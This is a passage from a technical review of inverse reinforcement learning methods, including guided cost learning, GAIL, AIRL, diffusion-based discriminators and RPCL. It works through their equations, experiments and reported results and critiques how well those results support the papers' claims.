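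A reward function with a well-chosen form can outperform a network while using far fewer parameters. In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) made the reward depend on the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. On Objectworld with 50 objects, this reward gave lower regret than the network. They also modelled visitors walking through a ceramics gallery, using 18 recorded paths for training. Their reward had 15 parameters and predicted the paths better than a network with 1,601. They tested on only four paths, so this is weak evidence about walking in general, but it fits the expectation that a flexible network does poorly on very little data.

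*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) trained its network on over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 metres long, from 13 people driving a modified golf cart on the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. The input was a 100 by 100 grid built from laser scans. Each cell contained the mean and variance of the scanned points' heights and whether any scan had reached the cell. The learned costs predicted the driving better than a carefully hand-designed cost map. They also remained usable when the experimenters introduced sensor calibration errors that made the hand-designed map fail. The Google Maps route model mentioned earlier applies IRL at a far larger scale.

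Training also lowered the reward of unvisited states in the driving data. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, found that every learned cost map contained extra obstacles beginning about 13 metres from the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrations in this experiment. The planner's routes went further, so states beyond 13 metres had expected visits but no demonstrated ones, like Z in the example.

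They first trained the network to reproduce a hand-designed cost map, to supply information the demonstrations lacked, and then refined it on the demonstrations. The distant obstacles remained, but the network handled slopes and stairs better and produced fewer spurious obstacles nearby. It also predicted human routes more accurately, scoring 0.182 on a measure of the distance between predicted and actual routes, compared with 0.218 without pretraining and 0.286 for the hand-designed map.

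### Estimating the expected visits from samples

Value iteration needs a table of all states and the probability of every transition. A simulated robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole has a state of 26 numbers. Dividing each number's range into ten intervals would give 10²⁶ cells, and for a real robot nobody knows the transition probabilities exactly. *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) avoids repeated value iteration by training a network to output a state's reward plus its discounted value, then calculating the reward from that sum. The method still needs transition probabilities for the visited states.

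Guided cost learning, the 2016 method of Finn and colleagues, needs neither the table nor the probabilities. It runs a policy in the environment and estimates Z from M sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(G(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)

Here q(τ) is the probability that the sampling policy produces τ. Dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others, a technique called importance sampling. In the three-ending example, suppose all rewards are zero and the policy ends in X half the time and in Y and Z a quarter of the time each. The weights exp(G)/q are then 2 for X and 4 for Y and Z. In 100 runs, X would typically occur 50 times and Y and Z 25 times each, so each ending receives a total weight of 100. The estimated shares are therefore one third each, which is correct because the rewards are equal.

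The correction fails for trajectories the policy never samples. If no run ended in Z, the estimate would leave Z out, and training would not lower Z's reward even if the network had set it far too high. The best sampling policy produces trajectories in proportion to exp(G), but exp(G) depends on the reward the learner is still trying to find.

Finn and colleagues therefore train the policy and the reward together. The robot runs the current policy a few times, the algorithm updates the reward network on all samples so far, and a reinforcement-learning step improves the policy under the new reward. A limit on how much the policy can change in one step keeps it from fitting an early, poor estimate of the reward too closely. The training objective also includes an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy from producing only one trajectory.

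In each small training batch, the demonstrations had to be added to the samples used to estimate Z. Otherwise the network could raise the demonstrations' returns indefinitely while the estimate of Z stayed low, which often happened in practice.

### Regularisation and robot results

Finn and colleagues found that penalising large weights is often not enough for a network, because different weights can have very different effects on the reward. They added two penalties on how the reward changes along a trajectory. Written for rewards instead of costs, they are

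[(rₜ₊₁ − rₜ) − (rₜ − rₜ₋₁)]² and [max(0, rₜ₋₁ − rₜ − 1)]²

The left-hand penalty applies to demonstrations and samples and favours rewards that change at a steady rate. The right-hand penalty applies only to demonstrations and penalises any drop in reward of more than 1 from one step to the next. It is based on the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal, which suits inserting a peg but hardly applies to keeping a pole balanced. In simulation, the left-hand penalty helped in all four settings tested, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The right-hand penalty helped in three of the four.

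Finn and colleagues then taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated both tasks by guiding the robot's arm. A hand-written cost function for the plate task had produced such forceful movements that one plate cracked. The team measured success at pouring by the percentage of almonds that reached the target cup. They compared their method with relative entropy IRL, which also uses samples but does not adapt the sampling policy.

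| Task and reward | Relative entropy IRL | Policy trained with the reward | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, no hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not reported |

In the pouring task, the policy poured well when the learner kept updating the reward while practising with the cup in a new position. When the learner reused a finished reward to train a policy for a new position, performance fell by more than half. Finn and colleagues concluded that for complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the policy and discarding the reward. That is sensible if the goal is only to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up the main advantage of IRL over copying a policy. Later work on BC-IRL directly measured how learned rewards overfit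 to the demonstrations.

They also tried to learn the reward from camera pixels and failed, because the demonstrations did not constrain the reward enough. The pouring reward instead used a few image features that a separate network had learned without labels. These 2016 results used small networks with one or two hidden layers, so they do not establish a limit on what larger networks can learn from images.

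Researchers still alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this scheme to payment fraud. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), the reward update widens the gap between the expert's return and the policy's return plus its entropy, while the policy update narrows it. In this form, the reward network works much like a classifier that separates demonstrations from the policy's behaviour.

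## Adversarial training of reward networks

Adversarial methods train a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the demonstrations rather than the learner's own policy. The policy receives more reward for behaviour to which the discriminator assigns a higher probability of being the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks, so the policy has to imitate the expert more closely as the discriminator improves. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use the same scheme to produce realistic images.

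### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, GAIL. In each round, the current policy acts in the environment, the discriminator D takes a training step on the new data and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a reinforcement-learning step with the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)). The two networks pull the same objective in opposite directions:

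min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy and λ is its weight. Ho and Ermon's own formula swaps the labels, so D is high for the learner, but the method is the same.

Ho and Ermon aimed to learn a policy rather than recover a reward. They proved that learning a reward by maximum-entropy IRL and then optimising it amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), matches the occupancy measures directly. In simulated physics tasks such as running and hopping, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a 3D humanoid, it equalled the expert at every dataset size tested, whereas behaviour cloning never passed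 60%. However, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / [ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)]

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. In the earlier example with three endings, 80% of demonstrations end in X, 20% in Y and none in Z. GAIL's rewards then depend on what the policy is currently doing:

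| Policy's shares of X, Y and Z | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Reward for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.22 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.64 | 1.10 | no data |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 | no data |

In the second row, Y earns more than X because the policy now chooses Y less often than the expert did, even though the expert chose X four times as often as Y. In the last row, the policy matches the expert, so D is 1/2 and the reward is log 2 for both endings. The reward measures how the current policy differs from the expert, so it becomes constant when they match. Fu and colleagues therefore consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

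### Keeping the reward inside the discriminator

A discriminator can keep the reward if it also receives the probability that the policy assigns to its own behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proved that a GAN of this kind is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL with sampled trajectories, the approach of guided cost learning. The discriminator for a whole trajectory is

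D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / [exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)]

where f is a learned function and π(τ) comes from the policy. Fu and colleagues, who call this method GAN-GCL, ran the first experiments with it. It worked poorly on all but the simplest task, because estimates based on whole trajectories vary widely and the discriminator easily overfits.

Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges one step at a time:

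D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)]

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Since D/(1 − D) equals exp(f)/π, this simplifies to

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s)

Summing each term over a run and averaging across runs turns the first into the expected return under f and the second into an entropy bonus. Together they form the objective of a maximum-entropy policy with f as its reward.

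When the policy matches the expert, AIRL's discriminator D is 1/2 everywhere, as GAIL's is, but this requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability, so f still contains the expert's preference. In the three-ending example, f is ln 0.8 = −0.22 for X and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for Y, a difference of ln 4, the same as in the maximum-entropy fit.

In problems with several steps, f is generally not the reward. It equals the expert's advantage:

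A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Maximum-entropy value iteration computes the action value Q(s, a) and the state value V(s). The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how good an action is relative to the alternatives in the same state. Since the expert's policy π_E is exp(Q − V), the advantage equals log π_E, so it is the reward described earlier that merely restates the policy. If a wall now blocks the expert's route, the advantage still rewards walking towards the wall.

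### Separating the reward from the shaping

To obtain a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is a state-only reward, and the other two terms are potential-based shaping with potential h. If each action has only one possible result and the true reward r depends only on the state, the expert's advantage has the same form:

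A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

When all states are linked in the sense described earlier, the two expressions agree everywhere only if g equals r plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. The learner trains its policy with the full f, then keeps g and discards h.

The proof needs all of its conditions. If g could depend on the action, it could contain its own shaping, because the state and action together determine the next state, and the split would no longer be unique. The proof also fails when transitions are random. Suppose an action can lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) takes two values for the same action, but the discriminator is optimal only if f equals log π_E(a|s), which has a single value. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f as a one-sample estimate of the advantage in such environments, but their recovery theorem does not cover this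 case. The theorem also assumes that training has reached the optimum.

### The original transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where every action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, but a version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and optimised a policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward produced an optimal policy, but the action-dependent reward produced one only slightly better than acting at random.

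In a second test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. During training it had to go around a wall on the left, but in the test it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a reward based on state alone reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled two of its front legs, then trained new policies on the learned rewards. Of these rewards, only the one from state-only AIRL made the ant move forwards. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs, less than half the 315.5 from training on the true reward. GAN-GCL with a state-only reward scored −43.4, and the policy that GAIL had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 when transferred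 unchanged.

These results are weaker evidence about reward networks than they appear. In the maze and ant experiments, g was a linear function, and only the shaping term h was a neural network with hidden layers. A linear g can assign reward to far fewer accidental regularities than a network can, which may have helped it transfer.

The state-only restriction also had a cost when the environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations per task, the average scores were:

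| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL with actions | AIRL, state-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 |
| Ant | 1537.9 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 |
| Half-cheetah | 1811.2 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 |

The restriction lowered the score by 2% on the swimmer, 12% on the ant and 52% on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) likewise found that the form of reward that allows transfer does poorly at imitation.

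### Rewards fitted to a moving policy

An adversarial reward only has to correct the current policy. Suppose the policy often falls over early in training, and the discriminator learns to give falling a low reward. Once the policy stops falling, no falls appear in the new data to keep that reward low. Fu and colleagues observed that a reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To reduce this forgetting, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. These samples still leave out behaviour that the policy abandoned earlier or never tried.

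The discriminator can also become too accurate. If it outputs nearly 0 for everything the policy does, GAIL's reward is nearly 0 everywhere, so it doesn't show which changes would improve the policy. Researchers call this saturation. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) explains that when the discriminator is perfect, the reward becomes constant and the policy's gradient vanishes.

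Near the other extreme, GAIL's reward rises steeply, from 2.3 at D = 0.9 to 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, so small changes in the discriminator can change the reward a lot. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, links this to unstable training and describes capping the reward as a remedy. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proposes a reward that always lies between 0 and 1. The paper argues that this reward works well because bounded rewards stabilise learning, whereas GAIL's formula also rewards nearly random behaviour.

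Saturation often starts with a few input features that distinguish the expert's data from the policy's. *PDM* (2026) studied legged robots that learn from reference motions, which the discriminator could recognise from a handful of features. Replacing these motions with physically feasible ones improved the robot's performance but only slightly narrowed the gap between the discriminator's outputs for the reference motions and for the policy's own. The more effective remedy was to train a second policy to track the motions on the same simulated robot, add random variation to its actions, and use its runs as the examples to imitate. All the input features then contributed to the discriminator's output. But too much variation made the tracking less accurate, so the reward may have become less informative about the expert's motion.

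Reducing discriminator saturation does not guarantee a useful reward. *TAD* (2026) used adversarial training to improve a robot policy that acts on images and instructions. One variant reduced saturation, leaving the discriminator about 78% accurate, but the robot succeeded in only 26.2% of evaluation runs, close to its starting level. In another variant, success during training peaked at 42% even though the reward was random noise, so a brief peak is poor evidence that a learned reward works.

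*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports results from using GAIL on Klask, a table game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball. Training was stable, but the discriminator was right only 55–60% of the time, barely better than chance, and the resulting policy played badly. The discriminator's output still fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, with a rank correlation of −1.0 between output and distance. The expert had been trained with a reward that included closeness to the ball, so the discriminator ranked positions correctly on this one feature. However, the differences in its output were small, and the policy did not exploit them.

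Researchers disagree about how much extra regularisation a discriminator needs. An earlier comparison concluded that good performance requires a penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output, at least for algorithms that reuse old data. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) tried a much wider range of settings and learned efficiently on all the same tasks without any explicit regulariser. A failure with one set of settings is therefore weak evidence against a method. This matters more when no true reward exists, because nobody can choose the settings by measuring true return.

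### Diffusion models as discriminators

From 2023 onwards, several groups built discriminators from diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise that training adds to their data. A diffusion model predicts the noise well for data like its training data and badly for unfamiliar data. *DiffAIL* (2023) put this prediction error inside the discriminator to help it generalise beyond the demonstrations. *SD2AIL* (2025), which also generates synthetic demonstrations, defines the discriminator as

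D(s, a) = (1/T) Σₜ exp(−Lₜ(s, a))

where Lₜ is the prediction error at noise level t. An error of 0 at every level gives D = 1, and an error of 3 gives D = 0.05. The policy's reward is still −log(1 − D).

A related method, DRAIL, computes the error twice, once with a label for expert data and once with a label for the policy's data, and compares the two. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) adapted DRAIL to robots and reports a more robust reward and less overfitting to the demonstrations than with a standard discriminator.

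A diffusion model trained only on the demonstrations and then frozen gives a reward that doesn't change, but *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) warns that a policy can exploit such a model by finding states that have a low prediction error yet look nothing like the expert's. It therefore keeps training the model on the policy's data as well, which can correct exploits as the policy finds them. *NEAR*, by contrast, recommends energy-based rewards over adversarial ones, because a reward that keeps changing gives the policy uninformative updates.

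Diffusion discriminators make the policy easier to train, but the discriminator left after training is still not a useful reward function. It is a classifier, so its ideal output is a constant 1/2 once the policy matches the demonstrations.

### Later tests of AIRL's transfer claim

Several groups found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defends the method and attributes the poor transfer to the reinforcement-learning algorithms these groups used with it. The paper compares proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's runs, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses older data and adds an entropy bonus.

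Their experiments covered three transfers between mazes and two between ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs of double length. In all five, rewards learned with PPO and then optimised with SAC gave results close to those from training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly, although SAC imitated the expert better than PPO did on four other simulated movement tasks. An algorithm that is better at imitation is therefore not necessarily better at recovering a reward.

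The explanation is less settled. Zhang and colleagues first argued that SAC's entropy bonus adds to the learned reward a term that depends on the policy, and hence on the original environment. In a later paper, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) instead emphasised the extra variance from reusing old data. Under either explanation, SAC should do worse, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them.

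Both papers also replace the requirement that all states be linked with a condition on the matrix P, which contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy. The condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The later paper proves that large random matrices almost always satisfy it, and concludes that AIRL's limits on transfer do not come from the method itself.

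However, this condition is not sufficient. It holds in the earlier example where every action leads to a uniformly random next state, because every entry of P is 1/|S|, but nothing about the reward can be inferred from behaviour there. The proof fails because it averages over the expert's actions, which drops the requirement that the equations hold for each action separately. The successful transfers are still good evidence for combining PPO and SAC in simulated mazes and ants, but the theory does not establish that the results extend to other environments.

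A test on recorded human behaviour also favours the state-only reward. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They froze each reward, trained new policies on it from scratch with PPO, and measured how often these reached the destinations of voyages kept out of training:

| Training signal | Destination reached |
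|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only g | 80.9% |
| GAIL's frozen discriminator | 61.7% |
| AIRL variant without the split into g and h | 59.1% |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

GAIL's result shows that its discriminator can contain a usable reward. A flat reward could not have taught the new policies to head for their destinations, so training must have stopped before D reached 1/2 everywhere. How much information remains depends on when training stops and how well the policy has learned by then, and GAIL's result varied more between runs than that of g. The advantage of g over the variant without the split supports Fu and colleagues' design. But the new policies sailed on the same map, and each move had the same effects as before, so the experiment did not test transfer to changed dynamics. A ship can also arrive without having taken a sensible route.

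## Learning the reward and the policy together to outperform the demonstrator

Tao and Cao designed reward and policy concurrent learning (RPCL) to train a policy that outperforms the demonstrations, whereas adversarial training aims to match them. Like guided cost learning, RPCL updates the reward network while the policy is still training, so it avoids solving a full reinforcement-learning problem for every new reward. RPCL beat its demonstrators on several simple tasks, but its loss function does not explain why, and on cart-pole most of the improvement comes from the rule that ends a run.

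### The algorithm

RPCL trains a state-only reward network g(s) alongside a policy network. When it updates the reward, it scores each trajectory by averaging the returns under several discount factors. Tao and Cao call this average the stereo utility:

U(τ) = (1/|Γ|) Σ G(τ, γ), summed over every γ in the set Γ

The engineer chooses Γ, which for cart-pole contains 0.9 and 0.995. Training minimises the loss

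L = −(1 − ρ) E[G(agent)] + ρ[U(newest agent trajectory) − U(demonstration)]

The expectation covers runs from any stage of training, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the G term and the margin term in square brackets. Each episode has up to three steps:

1. The agent completes a run and receives its rewards from the current network.
2. An actor-critic method, which trains a further network to estimate future returns, adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward. The reward network stays fixed.
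3. If the episode number has reached the next entry in the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …), the algorithm updates the reward network K times. Each update uses a demonstration, a new run of the latest policy and an earlier agent run. Afterwards, ρ shrinks by 1%.

Tao and Cao update the reward less often as training goes on, reasoning that a novice needs more guidance than an expert. They run 20 rounds of updates in 5,000 episodes, with seven in the first eight episodes and the last at episode 4,181.

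The schedule also limits the number of demonstrations. With K = 1, those 5,000 episodes need at most 20 demonstrations. For a simulated two-legged walker, Tao and Cao set K to 200 and allowed 2,000 episodes. These settings permit 18 rounds and up to 3,600 demonstrations, more than the number of training episodes.

### How the loss changes the reward

Minimising L raises the reward in states from earlier agent runs, with weight 1 − ρ. It also raises the reward in the demonstration's states and lowers it in those of the newest agent run, both with weight ρ. Suppose that every run is a single move, the demonstration ends in X, and both agent runs end in Z. If each state has its own adjustable reward, an update changes the two rewards in these proportions:

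| ρ | λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) | Change for X | Change for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | +0.99 | −0.98 |
| 0.50 | 1 | +0.50 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.20 | +0.60 |

With λ = 0.5, the update rewards the agent's behaviour as much as the demonstrator's, and with λ = 0.25, three times as much. Tao and Cao state that λ must be below 1, but every experiment starts with ρ = 0.99 and therefore λ = 99. The gradual reduction of ρ doesn't resolve this contradiction, because λ is still about 4.5 at the 20th round and would first fall below 1 at the 69th, which the Fibonacci schedule places at about episode 73 trillion.

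With a weight this large, the reward update is close to maximum-margin IRL, which searches for a reward that puts the demonstrations ahead of other behaviour by the widest margin. Tao and Cao's method minimises the agent's utility minus the demonstration's, which is the same as maximising the demonstration's lead, although they present it as the opposite of maximum-margin IRL and call it a "unidirectional minimum margin formulation". Wu, Tao and Cao (2024), in *Learn to Outperform Demonstrators via Reward and Policy Co-learning*, acknowledge the equivalence and say the idea is to push the agent to catch up.

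RPCL differs from standard maximum-margin methods in two ways. It compares the demonstration with a run from a partly trained policy, whereas the standard methods first find the best policy for each candidate reward. It also sets no limit on the size of the rewards. Abbeel and Ng limited the length of their weight vector, and Ng and Russell's algorithm, as restated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024), keeps every reward between −r_max and r_max.

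Without such a limit, RPCL's loss has no minimum. Doubling every reward doubles L, so once L is negative, scaling the rewards up always lowers it. Tao and Cao added the G term to keep the margin term from diverging, but the G term also grows in proportion to the rewards. In practice, the learning rate and the small number of updates determine the scale of the rewards. This scale does not affect the ranking of trajectories, but it can make policy updates too large or too small.

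The margin term also becomes harmful once the agent outperforms its demonstrator, because it still raises the reward for the demonstration and lowers it for the agent's better run. This conflicts with Tao and Cao's second requirement, that good trajectories receive larger returns than bad ones. The schedule limits the harm because the policy trains on a fixed reward for almost 1,600 episodes between the last two rounds. The agent can improve on the demonstrator during that time if the reward ranks better behaviour correctly, but the loss does not ensure this ranking.

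### Averaging over discount factors

Tao and Cao average over discount factors because the learner does not know which one the demonstrator uses. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had already shown that a wrong discount factor can mislead a learner, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

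However, averaging replaces one fixed set of weights on future rewards with another, without estimating the demonstrator's discount factor. With Γ = {0.9, 0.995}, the tenth state has a weight of 0.67 and the hundredth 0.30, compared with 0.96 and 0.61 for γ = 0.995 alone, so the average puts relatively more weight on early states. Averaging can also reverse the demonstrator's preferences. Someone with γ = 0.9 prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in 20 steps, which is worth only 0.24 to them. Under the average, the later reward is worth 1.03, so waiting is better.

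Tao and Cao tested four choices of Γ. The results are numbers of steps, and on mountain car fewer is better:

| Task | Γ = {0.9} | Γ = {0.995} | Γ = {0.9, 0.995} | Γ = {0.9, 0.99, 0.995} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1000 ± 0 | 998 ± 38 | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Mountain car, discrete pushes | failed | 146 ± 44 | 135 ± 22 | 135 ± 32 |
| Mountain car, continuous pushes | 384 ± 103 | 278 ± 71 | 273 ± 61 | 261 ± 70 |

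Most of the improvement comes from including a discount factor close to 1. With γ = 0.9, a state reached after 135 steps is weighted by less than one in a million, so the margin term gives the network almost no signal that the hilltop is valuable. On mountain car, averaging improves on γ = 0.995 alone by 2 to 8%. Tao and Cao call averaging critical for exceeding demonstrators, but these differences are too small to support that claim, particularly as the paper reports no variation between repeated training runs.

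Yao and colleagues tried to choose discount factors from data on several experts who share a reward but discount it differently. They tested combinations of discount factors in steps of 0.01 on three problems with three experts each, and only the true combination allowed a reward that explained all the experts. With two experts in the smallest problem, every combination allowed such a reward, and about 40% of those rewards transferred badly to new tasks. A single demonstrator, as in RPCL, gives even less information about the discount factor.

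In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) found that a discount factor smaller than the true one gave more expert-like policies on four kinds of grid task. A smaller factor reduces the number of policies that can be optimal, so the learner is less likely to overfit to scarce data. They chose the factor by cross-validation. For each of 20 candidates, they learned a reward from 80% of the expert's state–action pairs and counted how often the resulting policy disagreed with the expert on the rest. This procedure doesn't need the true reward, but it does need the expert's actions, which RPCL's state-only reward was meant to make unnecessary.

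The choice of discount factor also matters less for some methods and tasks. *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) varied it between 0.9 and 0.999 in GAIL on simulated movement tasks and found that neither raising nor lowering it improved the results.

### Results in simulation

Tao and Cao compared RPCL with the demonstrators and with policies trained on the true reward. The cart-pole and mountain-car results come from 1,000 random starts and the RPCL and demonstrator scores for the walker from 500 runs:

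| Task and measure | RPCL | Demonstrator | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, steps (more is better) | 1000 ± 0 | 716 ± 310 | 972 ± 148 |
| Mountain car, discrete, steps (fewer is better) | 135 ± 22 | 253 ± 143 | 135 ± 32 |
| Mountain car, continuous, steps (fewer is better) | 273 ± 61 | 417 ± 127 | 393 ± 120 |
| Bipedal walker, score (more is better) | 298 ± 27 | 288 ± 69 | 290 ± 25 |

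RPCL beat the demonstrator on every task, but some of the demonstrators were easy to beat. The cart-pole demonstrator was a standard controller designed for a simplified model of the system, with its output reduced to a push left or right. On discrete mountain car, the demonstrator took 253 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward needed only 135. The walker's demonstrator was stronger, and RPCL beat it by 3.5%.

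The walker's reward network has 28 inputs, but the state has only 24 numbers. The walker has four joint controls, so the other four inputs are probably the actions. That would make sense because the true score penalises motor torque, but the reward would then depend on actions as well as the state, and the demonstrations would have to include actions.

A second table in the paper gives different figures for the same tasks. The cart-pole demonstrator lasts 798 ± 287 steps there instead of 716 ± 310. Each step of discrete mountain car costs one point, so its scores should equal the step counts with a minus sign, but they do not:

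| Discrete mountain car | Steps in the step-count table | Score in the table of baselines |
|---|---|---|
| RPCL | 135 ± 22 | −143 ± 36 |
| Demonstrator | 253 ± 143 | −247 ± 135 |
| Trained on true reward | 135 ± 32 | −162 ± 41 |

RPCL therefore ties with training on the true reward in one table and beats it in the other. If both cart-pole figures for the demonstrator come from 1,000 runs, they differ by about six standard errors, which is too much to attribute to chance. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, and Wu and colleagues reprint both sets of figures. RPCL still ranks above its demonstrators, but small advantages over other methods are unreliable.

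The baseline results also suggest that RPCL's loss was not essential for beating the demonstrator. Maximum-margin IRL beat the demonstrator on cart-pole (983 against 798) and on both versions of mountain car, though not on the walker (274 against 288). Maximum-entropy IRL scored −123 on discrete mountain car, better than RPCL, but needed 30,000 episodes.

GAIL's score of 36 on cart-pole, in a version limited to 200 steps, is surprisingly low. GAIL's usual reward is positive at every step, so it should favour long runs even if the discriminator learns nothing. The low score may therefore be due to the implementation or its settings.

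### The drone test

Tao and Cao also trained a real drone to fly about 1.2 metres and land on a target. The demonstrator was a hand-built controller that flew level until it was within 0.25 metres of the target horizontally, then descended. RPCL used 279 training flights and 14 demonstrations, the number of reward updates that the Fibonacci schedule allows. Wu and colleagues report that the drone landed an average of 0.057 metres from the target in ten test flights, compared with 0.27 metres for the demonstrator.

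This is better evidence than the simulated tasks in one respect, because a constant reward could not guide the drone to the target, and plots at three heights show the learned reward rising towards it. But the demonstrations do not explain the drone's accuracy. The demonstrator's test landings were centred about 0.26 metres from the target, and the demonstrations were the reward network's only direct source of information about the target's location. The operator may have added information indirectly by stopping training, which had no preset end, once the drone was performing well. This selects a policy by the true goal, even though the learner never receives that goal.

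### The missing test of the learned returns

None of these experiments directly tests the requirement that good trajectories receive larger learned returns than bad ones. Tao and Cao report how well the policies perform and plot the reward over parts of the state space, but they do not compare the learned returns of better and worse runs. Wu and colleagues restate the requirement four years later and also do not test it.

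A successful policy is only indirect evidence, and the plots cannot replace the comparison of returns. The cart-pole plot shows the reward against cart position and pole angle, with both velocities held fixed. Tao and Cao describe it as a plane close to the true reward of 1 per step. With γ = 0.995, a reward of exactly 1 gives a run of 716 steps a return of 194.5 and a run of 1,000 steps a return of 198.7, a gap of 2%. If the shorter run passed through states whose rewards averaged 1.03, its return would be 200.3, higher than that of the longer run. A slight tilt in the plane could therefore reverse the ranking of the two runs, and we could detect this only by calculating their returns.

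Other methods for outperforming a demonstrator add information that RPCL lacks. Some learn from trajectories ranked by quality. In *Beyond-expert Performance With Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and Bossens, 2025), the learner explores beyond what the expert showed. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) updates the reward as the policy improves, as RPCL does, but learns from the outcomes of the robot's own attempts instead of demonstrations. The network learns to predict the probability of success, so a policy that surpasses earlier behaviour can receive a higher reward. This requires someone or something to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

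### How episode length teaches the reward

The nearly flat reward that works on cart-pole would be harmful on mountain car. A reward of 1 per step would give a 253-step run there a return of 143.7, while a better, 135-step run would get only 98.3.

RPCL's loss can find the right sign from run lengths alone. Suppose the network can adjust only a constant reward, the same in every state. The margin term then raises the constant if the demonstration has a higher utility than the agent's run under a reward of 1 per step, and lowers it if the agent's run has the higher utility. With ρ = 0.99, the G term is too small to matter in these examples:

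| Situation | Agent's utility | Demonstration's utility | Effect on the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, agent falls after 20 steps, demonstration lasts 716 | 13.9 | 102.2 | rises |
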